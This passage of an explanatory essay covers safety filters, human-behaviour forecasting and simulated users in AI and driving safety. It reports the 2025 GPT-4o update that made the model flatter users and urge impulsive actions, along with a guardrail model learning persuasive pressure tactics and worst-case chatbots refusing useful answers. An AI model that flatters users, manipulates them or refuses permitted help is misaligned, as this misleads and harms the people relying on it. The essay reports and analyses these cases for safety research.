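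A warning can change the bound if the bound excludes actions the person knows are harmful. Once the chatbot has explained that metal sparks, the analysis can leave out the metal bowl. But the AI has to estimate what the person knows, and a child who skipped the explanation could still use the metal bowl.

### What the filter guarantees

An assistant that always played this game would care about nothing except safety. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose a safety filter around an ordinary chatbot, with three parts:

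- The fallback is a strategy that aims only to avoid failure.
- The monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the chatbot's proposed action.
- The intervention rule lets the action through if it passes, and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback's own action.

They prove that if the monitor classifies the fallback as safe at the start, the filtered system never enters the inferred failure set. This holds for any chatbot inside the filter and any human behaviour within the action bound, because every action that passes the check leaves a working fallback for the filter to use if the next proposal fails. A poor fallback makes the filter intervene more often but doesn't break the guarantee.

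The theorem protects people only from failures that the AI can represent. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and can't detect its effect on the user. The remark harms the user, but the AI's state never enters the inferred failure set, so the guarantee still formally holds. The guarantee also stops applying as soon as someone acts outside the bound.

The monitor must also be correct. Bajcsy and Fisac's equation for the safety value takes the worst case over human actions but averages over what the AI might observe next. If nine observations in ten lead to a value of 1 and the tenth leads to −1, the average is 0.8 and the action passes, although it sometimes ends in failure. A monitor built on that average would not meet the theorem's condition. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned filters will offer only statistical assurances.

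### Training a filter on consequences

Bajcsy and Fisac later helped to build such a filter. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe ReGuard, a small language model (Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters) that they trained by trial and error in simulators. It learns a score, $Q$, for each action $a$ in state $z$:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

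where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, controls how much the future counts. The minimum carries a later crash back to the earlier choices that made it unavoidable. The same score serves as the monitor, through its sign, and as the fallback, which picks the action with the highest score.

In this equation, any human behaviour comes from the simulator rather than from an imaginary adversary, so ReGuard learns to handle the simulated person it trains with. This is a weaker aim than handling anyone whose behaviour stays within a bound.

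In the first task, a language model steered a car around two obstacles using only a written description of the scene. ReGuard and the other guardrails had full control in this comparison.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
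| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on consequences helped, but the monitor still flagged only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback could not recover. The theorem depends on identifying these actions correctly, and Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

They also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that stopped the simulation when it predicted that the next action would cause a failure. That guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulated car could vanish from the road, while a real car at speed would still need a safe path. Adding a recovery strategy hardly helped, because the guardrail predicted only one step ahead and detected the danger too late.

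In the second task, a shopping agent had to bring a basket's total under $50 before checkout by removing up to five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, and untrained Llama models with four or five, but eight baskets are too few to show much.

The third task is closest to a chatbot's situation, because the guardrail could only give advice. The driver was another language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and no real people took part. One version of the driver had no special instructions, and the other followed advice only if it seemed urgent.

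| Simulated driver | Reached the goal, alone | With ReGuard | Failed, alone | With ReGuard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The team supplied ReGuard with the correct steering direction, so this task tested whether it could persuade the driver. With the reluctant driver, it learned to stress the danger and to put the recommended action in capital letters. Even when ReGuard gave advice at every step, that driver failed in 46.5% of runs.

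A human driver might respond well to capital letters once. But people could learn to ignore a guardrail that issues messages at most steps, and these simulated drivers had no earlier trips to learn from. Bajcsy and Fisac also warn that someone could manipulate people with a system that models their reactions, and a guardrail that learns which phrasing makes people comply already has part of that ability.

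### Approval as a forecast

ReGuard learned from simulated crashes and budgets. Companies train general chatbots largely on people's opinions of their answers, and this brings in a different predictor. A reward model forecasts how much people will approve of an answer. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns a score $r$ such that the probability of someone preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

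$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If $A$ scores 1 higher than $B$, the reward model predicts that about 73% of people would prefer $A$. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. This favours answers that the reward model overrates, just as the driving planner favoured merges where it overestimated other drivers' willingness to brake. It also favours answers that people do like but that are bad for them.

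On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

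The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the clicks into a signal, but users haven't rated the answers that the model writes during training, so some part of the process has to predict those ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

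An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on forecast approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the honest answer wins as long as

$$0.6(1-w) > 0.4w,$$

which means that $w$ must be below 0.6. Let $w$ start at 0.1, and let three separate changes each add 0.2. Any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead, and so do any two. All three together raise $w$ to 0.7, and the training begins to favour flattery.

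Before release, OpenAI had a small number of users try the new model in a controlled comparison, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

That comparison was a closed-loop test with real people, but it missed the problem because it measured what they liked at the time. The forecast of approval may have been accurate, but the mistake was to treat approval as a sign that the answer was good for the user. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the results of an impulsive decision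 may take weeks to appear, and OpenAI may never learn of them.

OpenAI published no figures on the weights, the ratings or any harm to users, so outsiders can't check its diagnosis. Many people could have been affected, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

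### Language models in the role of users

Researchers can't ethically try out untested chatbots on suicidal people to see how the chatbots handle them, so many have a second language model play the user, much as simulated traffic stands in for other drivers. Bajcsy and Fisac make a good case for this. Language models have learned from an enormous record of human behaviour, and an AI built around one has played Diplomacy, a strategy game that depends on negotiation, without other players being able to tell it from a person. Designers could also ask a language model for many possible replies to a piece of advice, including hostile ones, and use them to build an action bound.

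AI agents can do better with simulated users than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulators gave all their details at once and stayed polite. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. The people were playing a role, with none of their own money at stake, so real customers may well be even less patient.

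Simulated users aren't always too easy, however. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a similar test. American participants succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks that simulated users had always failed, and on only 39.0% of those on which simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the first gap is probably due to chance, because the team sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs, and a task that failed five times might succeed on the sixth.

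The average gap between simulated and real success rates was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent also succeeded in fewer of the first group's tasks, 39.4% against 50.6%, so a company that relied on simulated users would be most misled about how well its product worked for the group it served worse.

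The most important question for an interaction loop is whether simulated users change their behaviour when the chatbot does. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna then wrote its own version of the user's next message. The table gives the share of messages that disputed the chatbot's reply or insisted on the user's view.

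| Chatbot's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real people responded mainly to whether the chatbot agreed with them, while simulated users responded mainly to whether it was correct and sometimes argued against the belief they were supposed to hold. The result most relevant to flattery is that a chatbot endorsing a user's false belief would meet resistance more than half the time in this simulation, but only about one time in eight with real people. A test built on this simulator could therefore wrongly suggest that users correct flattery by pushing back.

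Language models did the labelling in this study, including judging who was right, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Simulators also differ. In a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement about as strongly as real users did, but disputed the chatbot far too often overall. Huang recommends measuring each simulator's sensitivity to disagreement.

Training a simulator on real users' messages may make it more realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that UserLM, a model trained this way, generally came closer to real behaviour than other simulators. But on the customer-service tasks of Zhou and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter version of UserLM did worse than most general-purpose models, and it sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. UserLM may capture how people write but be unable to follow a complicated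 role.

### Simulating someone in distress

A wrong forecast could do the most harm to distressed users, and the evidence about simulating them is the weakest. Clinicians often find the simulations plausible. In *TalkDep* (2025), two clinical psychologists interviewed 12 simulated patients with different levels of depression and gave them an average of 3.92 out of 5 for realism and related qualities. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders also rated simulated patients above the midpoint of the scale.

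A larger test had mixed results. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with various levels of suicide risk. The clinicians largely agreed with each other, and with an automated judge, about whether the chatbot had behaved safely. They were less convinced that the simulated users were realistic or showed the intended level of risk and openness. The automated judge can therefore rate conversations reliably even if real people might never have them.

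Plausibility is also a weak standard for simulated users. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same safety test, notes that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A simulated user could therefore seem realistic to a psychologist because it sounds like a patient, yet poorly predict what people type to a chatbot.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour of simulated depressed patients instead of asking for impressions of them. It used seven language models and two simulation methods, and compared the results with a collection of human conversations. The people wrote 18 words per message on average, and the simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319. More than 40% of the people's messages stayed focused on the problem, with little reflection, through the first 16 turns. The simulated patients began to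 move on from the problem around the third turn, and by the fourth their messages were becoming more positive.

A chatbot tested on these simulated patients would seem to comfort them within minutes, whatever it said, and the test would rarely show what the chatbot does when someone is no better after an hour and it has run out of suggestions. But the human conversations used for comparison came from actors and crowdworkers, because real therapy records are private, so the comparison doesn't show how much the simulated patients differ from people in actual distress. Hoang and colleagues studied simulators designed for training counsellors, and other simulators might do better.

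*Lost in Delusion* (2026) based its 30 simulated users on 40 documented cases, but warns that they can't reproduce the full dynamics of real distress. One partial remedy is to test several possible reactions rather than rely on a single forecast of what the user will do. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios that branch according to the teenager's reaction. When the chatbot offers help, the simulated teenager accepts in one version and declines in another, and there are three reactions to a refusal. This works like a small action bound, because testers need to know only that some teenagers decline help, not how many. The test can still miss a reaction that no clinician thought of.

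### The cost of assuming the worst

Designers who can't forecast users well could assume that users will do the worst thing possible. *Science of Safe AI* comes close to this when it asks that AI systems cause no harm regardless of how users behave. Taken literally, that requirement would make a chatbot useless. Suppose someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. A person planning an overdose might misuse the answer, so a chatbot designed for the worst case would withhold it. But a parent with a feverish child might then guess the dose and get it wrong, so neither answering nor refusing is safe for every user.

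Bajcsy and Fisac accept that worst-case assumptions have often made machines too cautious, so their filter intervenes only when safety is at stake. This helps only if the bound is reasonable. If the bound includes a user who would misuse any answer, the filter will block every answer. Bajcsy and Fisac prefer not to weigh behaviours by likelihood, partly because a set of possibilities protects people whose behaviour is unusual in the training data. That is an advantage, because simulated users represent some groups poorly. But without likelihoods, a designer cannot balance the parent against the person in crisis.

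Enough chatbot users are in crisis that designers cannot ignore them. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT.

Caution is much less of a problem when a chatbot has a better fallback than refusing. Adding the word "microwave-safe" inconveniences nobody, and a chatbot can ask who the painkiller is for before it answers. Similarly, the scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues tested takes some credit away from a chatbot that asks an unnecessary question about suicide, but gives the worst rating to one that fails to respond to signs of risk.

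Even questions that are easy to answer can drive people away if a chatbot asks too many. Huang found that real users were more likely to leave after the chatbot had challenged them, while simulated users rarely left. Tests with simulated users therefore tend to underestimate how many people an overcautious chatbot would drive away.

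## Testing a predictor inside the loop

Simulated users can make a chatbot look safer than it is because they don't react as real people do. Researchers who forecast traffic usually avoid simulated people by using open-loop tests, which compare a predictor's output with recordings of real road users. But a predictor that does well on these tests may still make a car drive badly.

### Displacement error

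The usual score is displacement error, the distance between where a forecast put someone and where they actually went. If $d_i$ is that distance at moment $i$ and the forecast covers $T$ moments, the average displacement error (ADE) is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T}{T}.$$

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment only.

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb into a car's path. The table shows the pedestrian's distance from the edge of that path in a recording and in two forecasts.

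| Time | Recording | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 m outside | 1.2 m outside | 0.8 m outside |
| 2 s | 0.4 m outside | 0.8 m outside | At the edge |
| 3 s | 0.3 m inside | 0.6 m outside | 1.2 m inside |

Both forecasts are wrong by 0.2 m, 0.4 m and 0.9 m, so both have an average displacement error of 0.5 m and a final displacement error of 0.9 m. But in forecast A the pedestrian never enters the car's path, so a car that relies on it will keep going and may hit them. A car that relies on forecast B will brake a little harder than it needs to. Engineers could tell the two apart by subtracting the actual clearance from the forecast clearance. After 3 s, the difference is +0.9 m for A, which is dangerously optimistic, and −0.9 m for B.

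Many predictors produce several possible paths for each person, and researchers often score only the path closest to what happened, usually from a set of six. Suppose five of the paths have the pedestrian waiting and one has them crossing. If the pedestrian crosses, the predictor gets an excellent score even if it gave that path a probability of only 1%, and a planner that used the probability would have kept driving. This scoring method can't detect the kind of overconfidence that Zoox reported.

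### Accuracy on recordings and quality of driving

Tran, Wu and colleagues tested whether predictors with a lower displacement error make a car drive better (*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, 2023). They trained predictors on recordings from a traffic simulator and measured the predictors' errors on those recordings. Then they used eight of the predictors to guide a car in the simulator, among vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that responded to it. The car drove 50 short routes with each predictor, using either a simple planner or one that accounted for uncertainty and other people's reactions. Its driving score combined speed, smoothness and how often it came within a metre of someone.

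A predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on recordings was not significantly related to the driving score. With the sophisticated planner, predictors that were less accurate on recordings tended to get better driving scores, though with only eight predictors this could be chance.

The result changed when Tran and colleagues measured the errors each predictor made while guiding the car. Their figures imply that the correlation between error and driving score went from about zero to −0.77 with the simple planner, and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with the sophisticated one. A correlation of −1 would mean that driving got steadily worse as error rose. With eight predictors, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to pass the usual significance test, so only the −0.77 for the simple planner is convincing on its own.

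The two kinds of error differ because every predictor faces the same scenes on recordings, while in the loop each one affects how other drivers behave. Other drivers will go first if a predictor makes the car hesitate, and will brake or swerve if it makes the car push in. A high error in the loop can cause bad driving, but it can also result from it, since a car that drives badly provokes sudden manoeuvres that are hard to forecast.

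Better scoring can make recordings more informative. When Tran and colleagues scored only the closest of several forecast paths, the correlation improved by 0.70 with the simple planner, almost as much as it did in the loop. With the sophisticated planner, it improved by only 0.45, compared with 1.16 in the loop.

A test on recordings also leaves out how long a forecast takes. When the sophisticated planner had to work in real time, it drove best with a predictor that assumes everyone will keep moving at the same speed, scoring 0.753 out of 1. That forecast takes 0.001 s. HiVT, a neural network that takes 0.024 s, scored 0.616. With thirty times as long to plan, the two scored almost the same, at 0.761 and 0.753. An engineer who chose between them by accuracy alone would miss that the slower one leaves the planner less time to plan.

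### Tests of a machine's own path

Two studies from 2026 found a similar mismatch, showing that displacement error can be a poor guide to safety. In both, however, the machine was predicting its own path, so neither study tested forecasts of what other people will do.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studied VaVAM, a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path for the car. VaVAM drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets and adds reactive traffic. Its plans were closer to the human driver's path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median distance of 1.2 m) than in episodes that it completed (2.0 m). One possible reason is that a collision ends the episode before the car has had time to move far from the human's route.

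Their second experiment avoids this problem by smoothing the plans themselves while keeping each end point fixed. In 34 scenes this moved VaVAM's plans an average of only 3 cm closer to the human path, yet it raised the driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. Smoothing the plans of another network, UniAD, moved them 3 cm further from the human path and still raised the score from 27.8 to 37.3. Before smoothing, 44% of the points in VaVAM's plans broke a limit on acceleration, turning or sudden changes in either. A plan can pass close to every point on the human's path and still be too jerky for the car to follow.

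In the other study, *AirPlayground*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained seven drone navigation systems on the same flight recordings and flew them through 3D reconstructions of real places. In places the systems had trained on, the one with the lowest FDE, 0.81 cm measured 0.2 s ahead, reached its goal in only 21% of flights. The system with the highest FDE, 15.81 cm, reached its goal in 50% of flights, more often than any other.

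The team then sorted 180 encounters with obstacles by whether the drone's predicted path passed closer to the obstacle than the expert's path did. Differences of up to 2 cm counted as no change.

| Predicted path, compared with the expert's | Encounters | Average FDE | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the obstacle | 43 | 8.4 cm | 37.2% |
| About the same distance | 76 | 7.9 cm | 21.1% |
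| Further from the obstacle | 61 | 8.8 cm | 13.1% |

The average errors were nearly equal, but the drones that erred towards the obstacle hit it almost three times as often as those that erred away from it. The obstacles didn't move and no people were involved. Engineers could also sort forecasts of people by the direction of their error, but the dangerous forecasts would be those that put a person further from the machine than the person turns out to be.

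### Training on the machine's own mistakes

Closed-loop training gives a model practice at recovering from its own errors. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, the model plans its own car's path for the next 6 s and follows it for 2 s in simulation. It then plans again from where it ends up. Training penalises the distance between the new plan and the rest of the human driver's path, which teaches the model to steer back after drifting off course.

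The paper's largest reductions in collisions (27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% at a dense DeepScenario intersection) come from tests in which the car replanned once a second. The full results show that the reductions depend heavily on that interval.

| Data | Replanning | Collisions, open-loop training | Collisions, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | None (one 6 s plan) | 2.98% | 2.91% |
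| nuScenes | Every 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% |
| nuScenes | Every 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% |
| DeepScenario | None (one 6 s plan) | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| DeepScenario | Every 1 s | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| DeepScenario | Every 0.5 s | 14.04% | 5.81% |

At the DeepScenario intersection, a car using the model with open-loop training collided seven times as often when it replanned every second as when it followed a single plan. Closed-loop training reduced collisions by 79.5%, but most of that reduction came from removing the extra collisions that replanning had caused. Even after closed-loop training, the car collided less often if it never replanned.

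These results don't show that a real car should commit to a 6 s plan, because the other road users in the test followed their recorded paths. Nobody reacted to the car or did anything that the original driver hadn't already dealt with. But the results do suggest that constant replanning doesn't always protect against error. New measurements correct an old forecast only if the model can handle the position that its earlier plans led to. One of the drone systems in *AirPlayground* never reached its goal when it replanned at every control step, 50 times a second, but succeeded in up to 45% of flights when it replanned less often.

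In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) tested closed-loop training on three sets of driving data. With replanning every half second, it cut collisions by 22% on nuScenes, 35% on DeepScenario and 17% on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, models trained with and without it did equally well for the first 1.5 s, and then a gap opened and grew, as expected if small errors were building up.

They also found that the training method affected how well the model handled different replanning intervals. When training could adjust an earlier plan to make the next one easier, the model had its fewest collisions at exactly the replanning interval used in training. When the team prevented this adjustment, the model handled faster replanning better. A car that will replan ten times a second therefore needs testing at that rate, because a good result at one interval may not carry over to another.

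### Recorded and simulated road users

In the simplest closed-loop test, the machine moves freely while everyone else repeats recorded movements. The test is repeatable, and a poor model of human behaviour can't distort the comparison between two versions of the software. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* uses recorded road users in its tests for this reason.

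Testing a self-driving car against recorded traffic can make it look more dangerous or safer than it is, because the recorded road users don't react to it. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If another driver gave way in the recording, they will give way again however aggressively the self-driving car behaves. The car can even learn to wait for a gap in traffic that the recording guarantees, so it has no need to negotiate for one.

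Simulated road users who react can expose mistakes that don't show up in a recording, such as pushing in front of someone who won't yield. Designers can also make them unusually difficult. The hardest scenes in HUGSIM include aggressive drivers who may try to cause a collision. Testers can use these drivers to find weaknesses without knowing how common such drivers are, but they can't use them to estimate a crash rate, because that depends on how often real drivers behave this way.

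Some simulated road users hardly react, even though they are meant to. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* used a learned model to control about half the other road users during training, and attributes part of the improvement to their reactions. Yadav and colleagues, who include both of that paper's authors, report the same collision figures from a comparison of modelled and recorded road users but interpret them differently. They conclude that the modelled road users mostly repeated their recorded paths because the model had learned to rely on where each one eventually went.

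Most of the benefit of closed-loop training didn't depend on those reactions. When the car replanned every second, training with only recorded road users cut collisions on nuScenes from 2.74% to 2.24%, about two-thirds of the full improvement. When the car replanned every half second, the same training produced the full improvement. The model apparently learned to recover from its own drift, which is valuable but is a different skill from forecasting how a driver will respond.

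### When the simulator shares the predictor's mistake

A more serious problem arises when the simulated people come from the same human model as the predictor. They then share the predictor's mistakes, so the predictor looks accurate even where it is wrong. The same can happen with two different models if both learned from the same recordings, because they may be missing the same behaviour.

Suppose that when a car approaches at speed, 5% of real drivers who are creeping into its lane stop halfway, but only 0.1% do in the human model used for simulation. In 10,000 simulated encounters, about 10 drivers stop. The predictor gives a probability of 0.1%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. If the car crashes whenever someone stops, the simulation shows about 10 crashes, but the same number of encounters on real roads would produce about 500. Running ten million simulated encounters would make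 the estimated crash rate more precise, but it would still be about 50 times too low.

Tuning the planner in the same simulator makes this worse, because the planner may come to favour manoeuvres that work only on simulated drivers, who are more obliging than real ones.

None of these studies directly measures how many mistakes a shared model hides. The closest evidence comes from Yadav and colleagues, who tried and failed to use their prediction model to simulate other road users. Their attempt shows that a simulator built from a predictor can lack the reactions it is supposed to test. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated road users also differ from real ones. In their study, the predictor that assumes constant acceleration had the best driving score when the planner had plenty of time, possibly in part because the simulated road users moved more simply than people do.

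Engineers can check whether simulated drivers react at all by running the same scene twice, once with the machine going first and once with it waiting. If the other drivers take almost the same paths both times, they aren't reacting to the machine. Engineers can then compare the size of the simulated reactions with those of real people, as Huang did for simulated chatbot users. It also helps to test the machine against several models of human behavior built in different ways, and to keep some real encounters out of the data used to build the predictor and the simulator.

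These checks matter most when a company uses simulation to show that it has fixed a fault. After the Las Vegas crash, Zoox tested its update in simulation and on cars with drivers, but it didn't explain in its filing how the simulated driver reacted to the robotaxi.

### Supervised trials and staged release

In a supervised trial, real people react to the machine while a trained operator stands ready to take over. Such a trial is usually too small to measure a low crash rate, but engineers can detect a badly overconfident predictor fairly quickly by checking its forecasts against what people actually do.

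Suppose a predictor gives a 99% chance that the other driver will yield, but the true figure is 95%. In 100 such encounters, there is about a 74% chance that four or more drivers will fail to yield, compared with about 2% if the predictor were right. A few hundred encounters would therefore probably expose the overconfidence, even if the supervisor prevented every crash.

A trial can also separate the effect of the machine's actions from the effect of the situations that led to them, which recordings of ordinary traffic can't do. Engineers could randomly vary a harmless choice, such as whether the car starts to slow at 60 m or 50 m from a junction, and record how other drivers respond.

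Supervision affects a trial's results. When the supervisor takes over, nobody finds out how the other person would have reacted to the machine's next move. Pedestrians may also behave differently if they can see someone in the driver's seat. And the trial is safe only if the supervisor can step in. Uber wrongly assumed this was the case in Tempe.

In a staged release, a company installs new software on a few vehicles before the rest. This removes the supervisor but limits how many people a fault can affect. It is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare ones. Waymo apparently missed the fault behind its December 2025 school-bus recall while the software was in more limited use. According to the company, the faulty software dates from 20 August 2025 and was in broad use by mid-September, and the first event it traced to the fault happened on 22 September.

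Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, about one every four days across roughly 3,000 vehicles. If only 5% of the fleet had been running the software, there would have been about one citation every 12 weeks, so a company that waited two weeks between stages would probably have seen none. Looking for every encounter with a stopped school bus would work better than waiting for citations. Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring, without a citation.

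### Waymo's school-bus fix

The recall is also a useful check on whether fixes work. A change to the predictor triggered it, though it isn't a documented case of a wrong forecast. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The August software changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

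The filing doesn't specify which forecasts changed or whether they were wrong. The new predictor may have been more accurate, and a test on recordings might have shown an improvement. The fault appeared only when the planner combined the new forecasts with an older rule about getting out of the way. To catch it, engineers would have had to run the whole system through scenes with stopped school buses after each change to the predictor.

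Waymo's update prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, after validation it described as successful, and reported no collisions related to the fault.

A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update, and that it would examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents. A blog post about the regulator's filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), gives the query's number as RQ26006 and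 its opening date as 6 November. It adds that the total number of incidents is confidential in the filing and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The later incidents show that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update, but the update may still have made this less common. Suppose there were 10 incidents a week during the 8 weeks before the update and 3 a week during the 35 school weeks after it. The rate would have fallen by 70%, yet 105 of the 185 incidents (57%) would have come after the update. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed. Waymo's statement about citations has a similar weakness, because police and school districts don't record every violation.

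At least one later incident had a different apparent cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes it. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises it from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

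The November update couldn't have prevented this if the car drove on because of the remote assistant's answer. The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, but it relied on a person to answer correctly. A simulation in which the remote assistant is always right would miss this failure, so a test of the whole loop has to include wrong and late answers from remote assistants.

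## Rules on what a machine may assume about people

Regulators writing safety rules have to decide what to assume about how people will behave, much as engineers do when they test a machine in simulation. The rules for factory robots give a speed at which a worker might approach, and engineers use that speed to calculate a safe distance. The newest rules for automated cars contain few such numbers and leave the manufacturer to choose its own assumptions and argue that they are safe.

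### How far a robot arm must stay from a worker

Some factory robots work without a fence by using speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest worker, and the robot slows or stops before that distance falls below a minimum. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a method for calculating this minimum in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, it included that material in a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots.

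The minimum distance, $S$, has to leave the robot enough room to stop before the worker reaches it:

$$S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + A.$$

Here $v_h$ is the worker's speed towards the robot, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, $v_r$ is the robot's speed and $B$ is its stopping distance. $A$ covers errors in the measured positions and how far a hand could reach into the area before the sensors detect it.

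Suppose that a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the arm stops 0.3 s later after travelling another 0.15 m, and the allowances come to 0.20 m. Then

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 \text{ m}.$$

More than half of this distance allows for the person walking towards the robot. If a predictor forecasts that the person will stand still, and the system relies on that forecast, the first term drops to zero and the minimum distance falls to 0.45 m.

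If that forecast is wrong, the robot can't stop in time. Even if the sensors are perfectly accurate and the whole 0.45 m is free space, a person walking at 1.6 m/s meets the arm after about 0.18 s. By then the arm has been braking for less than a tenth of a second and is still moving at about three-quarters of its original speed.

ISO/TS 15066 doesn't let a designer shorten the gap between a robot and a person by predicting that the person will stay put. Unless the system monitors the person's speed, the designer must assume they move at 1.6 m/s in whichever direction closes the gap fastest. A monitored speed can replace that figure, but it only shows how the person is moving now, not whether they will stay put for the next 0.4 s. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps the same basic approach.

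A designer could better justify a smaller gap by citing the limits of the human body. Someone standing still needs time to reach walking speed. If they accelerate at 3 m/s², they cover 0.24 m in 0.4 s instead of 0.64 m, and the minimum gap becomes 0.69 m. But a person can throw out an arm much faster than they can start walking. ISO 13855, the standard behind the 1.6 m/s figure, uses 2 m/s for hand movements at short range, so the smaller gap might protect the worker's body but not their hands.

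Slowing the robot is a better way to save space. At 0.25 m/s, with the same braking force, the arm stops in 0.075 s and travels about 1 cm. The minimum is then

$$1.6 \times 0.175 + 0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.20 \approx 0.51 \text{ m},$$

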